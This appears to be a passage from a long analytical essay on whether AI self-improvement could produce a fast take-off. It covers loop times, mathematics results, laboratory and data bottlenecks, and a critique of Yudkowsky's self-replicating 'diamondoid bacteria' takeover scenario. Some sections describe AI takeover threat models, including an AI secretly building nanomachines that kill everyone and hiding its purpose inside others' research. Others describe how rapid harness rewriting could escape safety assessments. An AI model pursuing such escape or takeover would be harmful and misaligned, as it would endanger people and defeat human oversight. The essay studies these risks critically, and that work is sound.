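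Retraining delays progress much more if AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one version of Forethought's model, if the first run lasts 100 days, software reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. If the first run lasts 30 days, the 16 months fall to 10. The model sets no minimum length for a round, and Forethought expects some other limit to stop progress before infinity. Forethought also leaves open a very fast take-off that relies on fine-tuning and better tools, without retraining from scratch.

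Hardware takes longest. Ord suggests that it might take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. A better chip for existing factories takes less time, but somebody still has to design, manufacture and test it, and a new factory adds years of construction. Faster thinking shortens the design work but doesn't speed up construction or the delivery of machinery. Solomonoff's example depends on new hardware, so a three-month minimum understates how long each round would take. If each new generation of hardware took at least a year, speed would settle into doubling once a year.

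Companies can improve software many times on the same chips, so a slow hardware loop doesn't have to hold everything else back. But Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly, since each changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) makes a similar argument about harnesses. If a fixed model limits what any harness can achieve, as the paper assumes, rewriting the harness must eventually stop helping. If five rounds of rewriting use up most of the gains, the time until the next model matters more than the time until the sixth round.

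### A jump shorter than the delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a smooth equation that includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. He defines *R* as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones. However fast the rest of the research becomes, the growth rate of these gains can't exceed a fixed limit:

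greatest rate of amplification = ln *R* / delay

If *R* is 2 and the delay is half a year, a gain can at most double every six months. Hiring more researchers can bring progress closer to this limit, but raising the limit requires stronger feedback or a shorter delay.

The limit still allows very fast change. Burtsev simulates progress from AGI to superintelligence with a delay of half a year. He places AGI at 50 per cent of an assumed limit on ability and superintelligence at 80 per cent. The transition takes 72 years without feedback and 0.45 years in his fastest scenario. He chose the numbers to illustrate different kinds of growth, not to make forecasts.

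In that scenario, the jump from AGI to superintelligence takes less time than one round of self-improvement. The feedback driving the jump must therefore come entirely from systems that existed before AGI, whose improvements were already under way. A government that waited for AGI would have less than one round to react.

### Growth without a singularity

If rounds have a minimum length, a mathematical singularity, in which *A* becomes infinite, is impossible. Few people expect one, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field does. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the word "probably".

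Slower kinds of growth could still be too fast for oversight to keep up. Ord notes that if AI research became ten times as fast and then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. He also imagines a measure of ability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If this pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold without reaching a singularity.

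Short loops also make safety testing harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that companies schedule new safety assessments around training, so changes to the harness between assessments may go unexamined. At the pace of Xu's experiment, a model could rewrite its harness roughly 800 to 1,200 times in three months. Most rounds would probably achieve little, but an assessment at the end would test a different system from the one that existed at the start.

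Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. His other possible restrictions on self-improvement include enforced pauses and limits on how much capability can grow in a month. A compulsory wait between rounds would give people time to inspect each new system, but it wouldn't limit how much changed in a single round. In the example where each round adds the square of the current ability, ability rises from 42 to 1,806 in the fourth round.

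## Fast progress in mathematics and slower progress in the laboratory

Self-improvement produces only better AI, however short each round becomes. Curing a disease or building a weapon also takes knowledge of the rest of the world, and people get much of that knowledge from experiments. Mathematicians hardly need experiments, so mathematics shows how fast AI can make discoveries when nobody has to grow a cell culture or wait for a machine part.

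### AlphaZero and the perfect simulator

The best-known case of very fast learning is AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates which side will win. AlphaZero uses these suggestions to search ahead as it plays a game against itself. When the game ends, the rules determine who won, and training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the result and its suggestions come closer to the moves AlphaZero chose after searching. AlphaZero then uses the improved network in the next games. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news report from July 2026, says that AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours.

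Yudkowsky cited AlphaZero's success at Go as evidence that AI can advance quickly. Cannell replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a tiny program can predict exactly how any move will change the board, so a small, fast network can play well and making it bigger soon stops helping. He also saw no sign that AlphaZero learned more from each game than a person does, since it played far more games.

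A program can learn Go quickly because a simulated game takes very little time. A million hour-long games against human opponents, played one after another, would take about 114 years, but computers can play thousands of fast games at once. This speed probably matters more than the simplicity of Go. Dota 2, the video game that one of Cannell's readers raised as a counterexample, is far more complicated, but developers can also run it as often as they like.

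### Thirty-two problems in six months

Proof assistants such as Lean give AI equally reliable feedback in mathematics, and progress there since 2025 has been extremely fast. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard problems, and Tier 4 is its research-level part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. It had revised the problems since the launch, so the two tests weren't identical, but the revision is unlikely to explain much of the rise.

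The people who write FrontierMath problems already know the answers. For unsolved problems, the best overall count comes from djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, who ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved and when. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the total from 1992 to 2025 was below 32, or less than one a year. The recent annual rate is therefore about 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the average.

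Counting mentions favours famous problems, which aren't necessarily the hardest. Mathematicians may mention a conjecture often because many other results depend on it. But an advantage of the method is that nobody picked the problems because they suited AI.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous problem of all. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean code, which a computer can check, so people mainly have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. In few other fields could people check a result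 of that length so quickly.

Counterexamples are a minority of AI's results in mathematics, even though a long enough search may turn up the one case that refutes a conjecture. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 21 per cent of these results were counterexamples.

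### How many problems AI fails to solve

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI fails. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". For OpenAI's October release, the number of attempts is known. Its model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9 per cent. Of these results, 63 per cent were full solutions, equal to about 6 per cent of the problems tried, and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000.

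*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, quotes Tao's complaint and describes a test designed to address it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Bloom tracks on a website. Quanta Magazine reports that the site changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although people had solved some of these years earlier. By August 2026, 652 were still open. Bloom chose 68 of them for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four models solved none.

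AI does far better when a short proof exists. First Proof (2026) is a project that tests AI on research mathematics. In October 2026, it gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human input. The best, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems for $1,888. It was built on GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven by itself for $36.

These tests suggest that AI can now do many of the steps in a mathematician's research cheaply and within a day, but still fails at most hard open problems. Since AI systems can try thousands of problems, even a success rate of 6 per cent produces hundreds of results. Looking only at the successes can give a misleading idea of the cost. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing used to solve ten earlier problems cost about $2,000,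 or $200 each. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed more than that for each problem in their test, and Astra still failed 97 per cent of the time.

### Where an experiment spends its time

A theorem doesn't change the physical world by itself. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) regards the October results as real progress but says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. His example is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals. The new method's running time grows as *n* × (log *n*)^0.9999999999999, compared with *n* × log *n* for the usual method. For a billion data points, this would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new method had no extra overhead. Aaronson expects some of the new ideas to be useful eventually, once people or AI systems understand them well enough to apply them elsewhere.

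Applying an idea to materials or living things usually takes experiments, and many of them have to be done one after another. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a better battery material. It tests each candidate by charging and discharging it for two weeks, then uses the result to choose the next one. If the staff also spend two weeks thinking between tests, 25 rounds take nearly two years. An AI that thought instantly would cut this to just under one year. More equipment would let the laboratory test more candidates in each round, but a round would still take two weeks.

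According to Transformer, both sides of the debate about fast take-off mostly accept such delays. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to speed up biology enormously, but even he agrees that experiments done in sequence will slow progress. The report's most extreme example is an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow human ageing.

Self-driving cars show how much slower learning can be outside a simulator. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that developers followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours. Safety and other practical concerns limited how fast each version could learn. Cars are an imperfect guide to laboratories, because a failed chemistry experiment rarely endangers bystanders and a robot can repeat it overnight. The case supports the claim that physical trials slow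 learning, but it doesn't show how much time AI could save in chemistry or medicine.

### How much judgement gets out of each measurement

The laboratory in the battery example could also save time by needing fewer rounds. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, considers this the most important part of science. He objects that Pope's example of an AI working quickly through biological data treats data as the only limit. If data were the only limit, counting an AI's new laboratory datasets and training runs would show how far it had gone beyond human knowledge, which he calls "complete nonsense".

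Byrnes lists selecting good ideas as one of three ingredients of open-ended progress, and he distinguishes two ways of doing it. People can test an idea against new evidence, or judge whether it is plausible, consistent and compatible with what they already know. Natural selection relies entirely on tests and needs an extraordinary amount of trial and error, while mathematicians without proof assistants rely entirely on judgement. Most science mixes the two. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and judgement to the engine and steering wheel, because somebody has to work out which measurement would be informative, how to make it and what the result means.

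As evidence, Byrnes says that in any field of science or engineering, some people made far more lasting progress per measurement than others. He adds that the data a scientist needs may already exist in published papers that nobody has analysed properly, which he says happens all the time in his own work on neuroscience. An AI that had read every paper in a field could make discoveries from such data without waiting for new experiments.

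If better judgement reduced the battery project from 25 rounds to five, an AI that thought instantly would finish in ten weeks, about a tenth of the original time, without faster laboratory equipment. But judgement can't remove the last few tests, because a material may fail in a way that nobody could have predicted from the literature. Better judgement helps even less when a single test takes decades. Researchers studying ageing might find a blood test that predicts a drug's effect much sooner, but they would first have to show that the prediction is reliable.

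Byrnes raises the objection to his own view that the fields that depend most on judgement, such as moral philosophy, economics and military strategy, have arguably made the least progress over the past fifty years. He sees some truth in this but thinks it is greatly overstated. Mathematics is an obvious counterexample, but its standards of argument are unusually strict, so it may be the field where judgement works best.

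The results of 2026 are only partial evidence that AI has this kind of judgement. When Lean checks the proofs, a model can succeed by producing many attempts, even if it is bad at telling which are promising. First Proof is more informative because its scoring penalised wrong answers more than missing ones. Every submission from the one system built on an openly downloadable model contained major errors. GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right on the same problems, so this judgement seems to be improving in the strongest models.

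A fairer test of Byrnes's claim would give an AI and a group of experienced scientists the same laboratory and budget, then count how many experiments each needed to reach a given result. If the AI needed a tenth as many, people who expect the need for experiments to keep progress at its present pace would have to revise their forecasts.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, has a different reason to doubt that AI could master the world by thinking. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they practise, and that most practice requires contact with the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better and better at tests and appear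 to approach superintelligence, without gaining the same ability outside.

His argument begins with the data that AI companies have. Programmers leave a record of their work in the code, so a model that learns to predict code learns to do the work. For most other jobs, the available text only describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiation, but hardly any complete records of negotiations and their results.

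The usual answer is that AI could learn to get more from less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than driverless cars have needed. Reed replies that efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. He doesn't think simulations can supply those data, because a system can't build a realistic simulation of a task it doesn't yet understand, or tell whether its practice is working. Even in programming, he notes, the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test.

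Reed's deepest objection to simulation, which he says is also his most speculative, is about markets. He argues that nobody knows what customers will want until they choose, so the information doesn't exist before a product goes on sale. This seems right for a company designing a new phone, but it has little bearing on science. A protein folds the same way whatever anyone wants, and physicists can often calculate a result before they measure it. Reed believes that a data centre couldn't cure Alzheimer's disease, but to argue this he has to rely on his points about practice and missing data.

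Tom Davidson, who gives the optimists' side in Transformer's report, thinks an AI could develop an efficient learning method in digital environments, then apply it to physical tasks with only a little real-world data. If a system could quickly learn law, Pokémon and how to predict drug discoveries, it would probably have found a method that works in many fields. AI companies' yearly spending on outside data has also risen to billions of dollars within two years, and Davidson expects the market economy to "find a way".

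Reed doubts that an isolated AI could develop such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But developers could hold back whole categories of games, programs and scientific questions, and check how quickly the system learned them. This would be an imperfect test of learning in a factory, but it would measure more than skill at familiar tests. Davidson's case is also incomplete, because learning a new video game quickly doesn't show that a system could learn to run a chemical plant, where mistakes are expensive and there is no score to learn from.

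Even AI research may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Reed told Transformer that it requires research taste, running enormous computing clusters and, before that, making the chips. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera and explaining each action. He suspects that companies would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use the new kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen a take-off by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already sees a shortage of the experts that the work requires.

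The mathematical results fit Reed's account fairly well, because mathematics has plenty of written examples and its answers are easy to check. Abilities also remain uneven among tasks that are easy to check. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored three points below Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. AI is improving at more practical work too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, compared with 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reed could fairly answer that this is another benchmark. An AI that quickly became good at a job without having records of people doing it would be a stronger challenge to his view.

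### If AI raced ahead only where answers are easy to check

Cunningham and colleagues have worked out what would follow if AI improved mainly at verifiable tasks. They separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research, so better algorithms could lead to still better ones at an accelerating rate while the economy changed little.

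For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, two numbers must add up to more than 1:

strength of the feedback + change in how much algorithms help broad capabilities > 1

The feedback strength is the percentage by which algorithmic progress speeds up when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If it is above 1, the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising. The other number is negative if each further gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities less than the last. Suppose the feedback strength is 1.3 and the other number is −0.5. Their sum is 0.8, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capabilities slows down. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 23 per cent, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 13 per cent.

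This could happen if larger and more efficient models became superhuman at optimising programs but lacked the data to improve at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They would still expect real but very uneven effects on the economy, because programming and other verifiable work are valuable. They also think narrow progress might eventually spill over into tasks that are harder to check. In January 2025, Byrnes described an early case of partial spillover. Training on problems with known answers had helped models with new problems in science and mathematics, but he had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry.

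The distinction between narrow and broad progress weakens the argument for fast take-off at the step from better AI to power over the physical world. A company's AI systems could improve their own algorithms every week and settle famous conjectures while its drug candidates still had to wait for trials, as other companies' do. Whether biology then progressed very fast, as Amodei expects, would depend on how many experiments good judgement could make unnecessary and how long the rest took.

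Fast progress in only a few fields could still be dangerous, because an AI skilled at hacking could do harm without waiting for laboratory experiments. Success at hacking is easy to check, since an intruder either gets into a system or doesn't, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

It might also widen the gap between capability and alignment that Chen and colleagues worry about, because, according to Byrnes, using advanced AI safely is one of the problems that have no perfect judge.

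## Self-replicating nanomachines

An AI that made a discovery would normally still need factories to turn it into physical power. Yudkowsky's best-known way around this is a machine that copies itself. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he develops an idea he had put to Hanson, that an AI might need only a few proteins ordered by mail. In his scenario, an unsuspecting person mixes the proteins, which form a crude molecular factory. The factory leads to sturdier machines that he calls "diamondoid bacteria". These multiply using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at once.

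Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and might well find something better. He claims more generally that a sufficiently capable mind with a fairly ordinary connection to the world could soon become overwhelmingly powerful "independent of human infrastructure". The nanomachines are his example of how it could do so without decades of construction.

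### Drexler's factories and Smalley's fingers

The idea of such machines comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers" that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions, a method now called mechanosynthesis. Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random, whereas assemblers would control which molecules met and where.

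He later designed a desktop factory with conveyors and positioning arms. According to GiveWell's 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, he calculated that each device would carry out over a million operations a second and that the machinery could double its own stock in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At 10,000 seconds per doubling, a trillionth of a gram, roughly the weight of a bacterium, would grow to a tonne in sixty doublings, or about a week.

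Energy wouldn't prevent this at first. Making a kilogram of diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, about as much as burning a kilogram of coal releases. But growing from half a million tonnes to a million in 10,000 seconds would take about 1.7 terawatts, roughly half the world's average electricity output. There would therefore be very many machines before energy became a serious limit, so the main doubts are about chemistry.

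The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which he and Drexler argued about it. Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them.

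Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them couldn't make anything unstable in water. He added that biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody had mastered. Drexler said his factories would be dry. He argued that atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so an arm only has to position the molecule as a whole, and that keeping molecules apart until they are needed prevents most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

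Experiments could show how long the list is, but hardly anyone had done them. According to GiveWell, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but didn't trust them as predictions. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive.

Drexler also told Smalley that the factories he proposed would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". People would supply a desktop factory with power and purified materials, whereas diamondoid bacteria would have to find their own power and materials outdoors and fit all their manufacturing equipment into a body small enough to float. Drexler could therefore be right about factories even if Yudkowsky's bacteria are impossible.

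### Ten months with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous computational physicist, investigated how far research on such nanomachines had got. Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" about two years earlier. The closest real research was diamond mechanosynthesis, the attempt to build diamond by placing carbon atoms with a tool. "Diamondoid" usually refers to small cages of carbon and hydrogen with the same structure as diamond, although some enthusiasts use it for any very stiff material.

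The Nanofactory Collaboration, whose leading members were the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, began this work in the early 2000s. The group planned to place single atoms, then build complex structures, then build those structures in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical.

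One paper examined how a tool could place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing a brick to your hand, gluing the brick to the foundation, and then ripping your hand away, which works only if the bond to your hand breaks first. In the calculations, pulling the carbon pair back off the diamond took less energy than leaving it behind. The better of two tools failed four times out of five in simulation. A later paper claimed that it would work every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Tools that touched each other could also fuse, which would be a serious problem in a factory using many of them side by side.

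Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had joined after criticising the idea in a debate, led the only experimental team. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond, starting in 2008, and got only a few poor images. Without a clear image of the surface, they couldn't have known whether they had placed an atom on it.

Silicon is much easier to work with than diamond. A researcher who damages the microscope's tip can often restore it with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Flat, clean diamond surfaces also took much more work to prepare. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and had more success. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without putting any carbon on diamond.

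titotal guessed that at the pace of research in 2023, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts have often been too optimistic, and in 1999 Yudkowsky himself guessed that the technology would arrive by 2010. Still, one team's ten months of work is a small effort. The team never got as far as testing whether the reaction itself would work.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

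In 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, got the basic operation to work on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. Cowie's team replaced the tip with a flat silicon chip and used tall molecules standing on the surface as both tips and tools. Each molecule has a diamond-like cage containing a germanium atom, with two carbon atoms attached to the germanium. The researchers remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot, then bring the chip and the molecule together in tiny steps until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When they pull the two apart, the carbon's bond to the germanium breaks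 and the carbon stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The largest pattern had nine pairs of carbon atoms arranged in an X. The team also attached a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four atoms.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) showed that the outcome depends heavily on the tool and the surface. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the same tool left its carbon behind only about half the time. It often pulled out a silicon atom instead, and the researchers could rarely plan more than about five steps. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, including 100 at −196 °C.

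These results count against the strongest version of Smalley's objection, because they show that a machine can do precise chemistry by position alone, without water, enzymes or extra fingers. His prediction about the list of reactions has held up better. So far the list consists of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon. The results also support the theorists. The essay *Mechanosynthesis* connects the experiments to more than two decades of theoretical work by Freitas, Merkle and others.

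A self-replicating machine is still extremely far away, partly because errors accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. Cowie and colleagues built an eight-carbon pattern in four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, which gives about a 70 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. Even at 97 per cent per step, a hundred steps would all succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. A piece of diamond the size of a small bacterium contains about 180 billion atoms, compared with the eight carbon atoms in the pattern.

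Better tools and error correction would help. Blue and colleagues have shown a simple form of correction by removing stray silicon atoms. But the carbon experiments took place in a near-perfect vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each carbon pair used up a tool molecule that chemists had made beforehand, and the apparatus could not build a copy of itself.

Protein design is closer to practical use. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a digest of the field, reports that a new company is commercialising small designed proteins that target cell receptors, and that researchers have found ways to fold DNA into chosen shapes faster and with higher yields. This progress makes it more plausible that custom proteins could assemble into something useful, which is the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario. It lends less support to the next step, from soft proteins to hard machinery. The physicist Richard Jones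 told GiveWell that he doubted this step was feasible, and CBN didn't attempt it because its work started with silicon chips and a microscope.

### Heat, metals and water

A machine that lived outdoors would face problems that a tool in a vacuum avoids. Sceptics have raised several, starting with heat. A 3D printer melts plastic in one place while the rest of the machine stays cool. The time that heat takes to spread grows with the square of the distance:

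time ≈ distance² / thermal diffusivity

In water, heat takes about 12 minutes to spread a centimetre but only about 7 microseconds to spread a micrometre. A machine the size of a bacterium could hardly keep one part hot and another cold, so it would have to assemble its materials at about the temperature of its surroundings.

Scarce elements would also slow a self-replicating nanomachine down. Algae often stop growing for lack of iron, although they need only traces of it. A replicator made largely of metal would run short much sooner. Metals also react with air and water. If a machine built an aluminium part one atom at a time, each new atom would be exposed on the surface, and the part would end up as aluminium oxide.

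Carbon is easy to find, but the reactive molecules needed to build diamond would destroy enzymes and react with water. The machine would therefore need a vacuum inside and a way to keep bringing in materials without letting in air. Its small parts would tend to stick together without liquid, but adding liquid would expose it to the limits that Smalley described and make its arms shake constantly from the heat. Sceptics also ask how a machine with a diamond shell could divide, since nobody knows how to take diamond apart atom by atom at low temperatures.

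These are good reasons to doubt a small diamond machine that runs on air and sunlight. They are weaker against Drexler's factory, whose operators could maintain a vacuum and supply the right molecules. They also don't rule out mixed designs, in which something like a cell grows and a separate dry machine makes a few special parts. But a mixed design would need a working interface between wet and dry chemistry, and nobody has built one.

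### Why simulation gets expensive

An AI might try to solve these problems on a computer. Physicists know the relevant equations, but solving them exactly is impractical for all but tiny systems. Describing *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction takes about *K*^(3*N*) numbers. With ten points in each direction, describing the 28 electrons in one sodium and one chlorine atom would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

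Physicists therefore use approximations. The computing time of one common method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the common method and 100 minutes with the more accurate one.

| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
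| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

More computing power doesn't help much. A thousand times as much would let the more accurate method handle fewer than six times as many electrons in the same time. titotal concludes that better theory won't make experiments unnecessary, although machine learning can speed up some calculations.

But an engineer rarely needs to simulate a whole machine atom by atom. Chip designers study a transistor in detail once, then treat it as a simple switch in a circuit with billions of them. An AI could do the same with molecular parts, and might find better approximations. The amount of computation that simulation requires is therefore a weak argument against nanomachines in general, though a stronger one against designing a complete nanomachine before anyone has tested its parts.

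### Getting it right the first time

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the superintelligence has little or no chance to experiment before its machines have to work. Critics answer that intelligence can't replace measurements that nobody has made. An engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have thoroughly tested every component on it. Nanomachines have no comparable set of tested components. An AI would have to invent the parts and predict how they would behave together, and secrecy would make this harder. The AI could hide its purpose inside someone else's research, but experiments on unrelated subjects wouldn't tell it much about nanomachines.

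Yudkowsky replies that people have underestimated what intelligence can do with existing data. In MIRI's list, he recalls critics questioning whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He says he heard this objection less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 became very good at predicting their shapes. He also points out that an AI wouldn't have to predict the behaviour of every possible protein if it could find a few that fold especially predictably.

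AlphaFold is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an AI must simulate everything exactly, but it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. It showed that an AI can get far more out of measurements than most experts expected, but it needed measurements to learn from, and hardly any exist for nanomachine parts.

An AI could also try many designs at once. If each of 5,000 designs had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be more than 99 per cent. But the chances wouldn't be independent if the AI had misunderstood something that affected all the designs, such as how strongly two surfaces stick together. The designs could then all fail for the same reason. The AI could deal with this by using data from its first machines to build better ones, but that would be a research programme, which takes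 time and equipment.

Daniel Kokotajlo pressed titotal on this in the comments. He thought the important question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that they would produce some kind of extremely powerful nanofactory, but about 5 per cent that it would use diamondoid. titotal was over 95 per cent confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, and at most 10 per cent confident in a diamondoid nanofactory.

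They disagreed more about speed. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck, because people in laboratories work at a human pace and an automated laboratory would take years to build. Kokotajlo thought people who simply followed an AI's instructions could work much faster, and that superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants" could build the laboratory in a year or two. titotal answered that somebody in that nation would probably warn the rest of the world. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 per cent figure, and thought titotal's figures were no better.

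The need for experiments is a strong objection to the claim that an AI could build nanomachines secretly and almost immediately, but a much weaker objection to the claim that superintelligences could build them in a large, open programme with their own laboratories. However, an AI that had a whole nation working for it would already have much of the power that the nanomachines were supposed to provide.

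### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky's best argument for feasibility is that self-replicating molecular machines already exist. Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight and contain general-purpose protein factories. Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes with plenty of food. The laws of physics therefore don't forbid such machines.

Yudkowsky also expects a designer could do much better than evolution, which mostly has to work through small changes that are each useful. A wheel and its bearing are useless without each other, so evolution has rarely produced freely rotating wheels. Proteins are chains with strong bonds along their length, but much weaker forces usually hold the folded chains in shape. He thinks a designer could use strong bonds throughout, and that the resulting machines would be to bacteria as aeroplanes are to birds.

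The existence of cells doesn't show that all these improvements can be combined. Cells can copy themselves partly because their bonds are weak. An enzyme grips a molecule, changes shape and lets go, and a cell can take apart a worn-out protein and reuse the pieces. Titotal's comparison to glued bricks illustrates what can go wrong when every bond is strong. Some algae do grow hard silica shells, so the barrier isn't absolute, but the soft, wet interior of the cell does the copying.

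Aeroplanes fly faster than birds, but their designers could ignore reproduction because a worldwide industry supplies the parts. People have built machines that beat living things at many tasks, but none that copies itself from air, water and sunlight, which living things have been evolving to do for billions of years. Cells are excellent evidence that self-replication is possible and reasonable evidence that somebody could improve on particular features of them, but weak evidence that a machine could be as tough as diamond and also reproduce outdoors as well as algae do.

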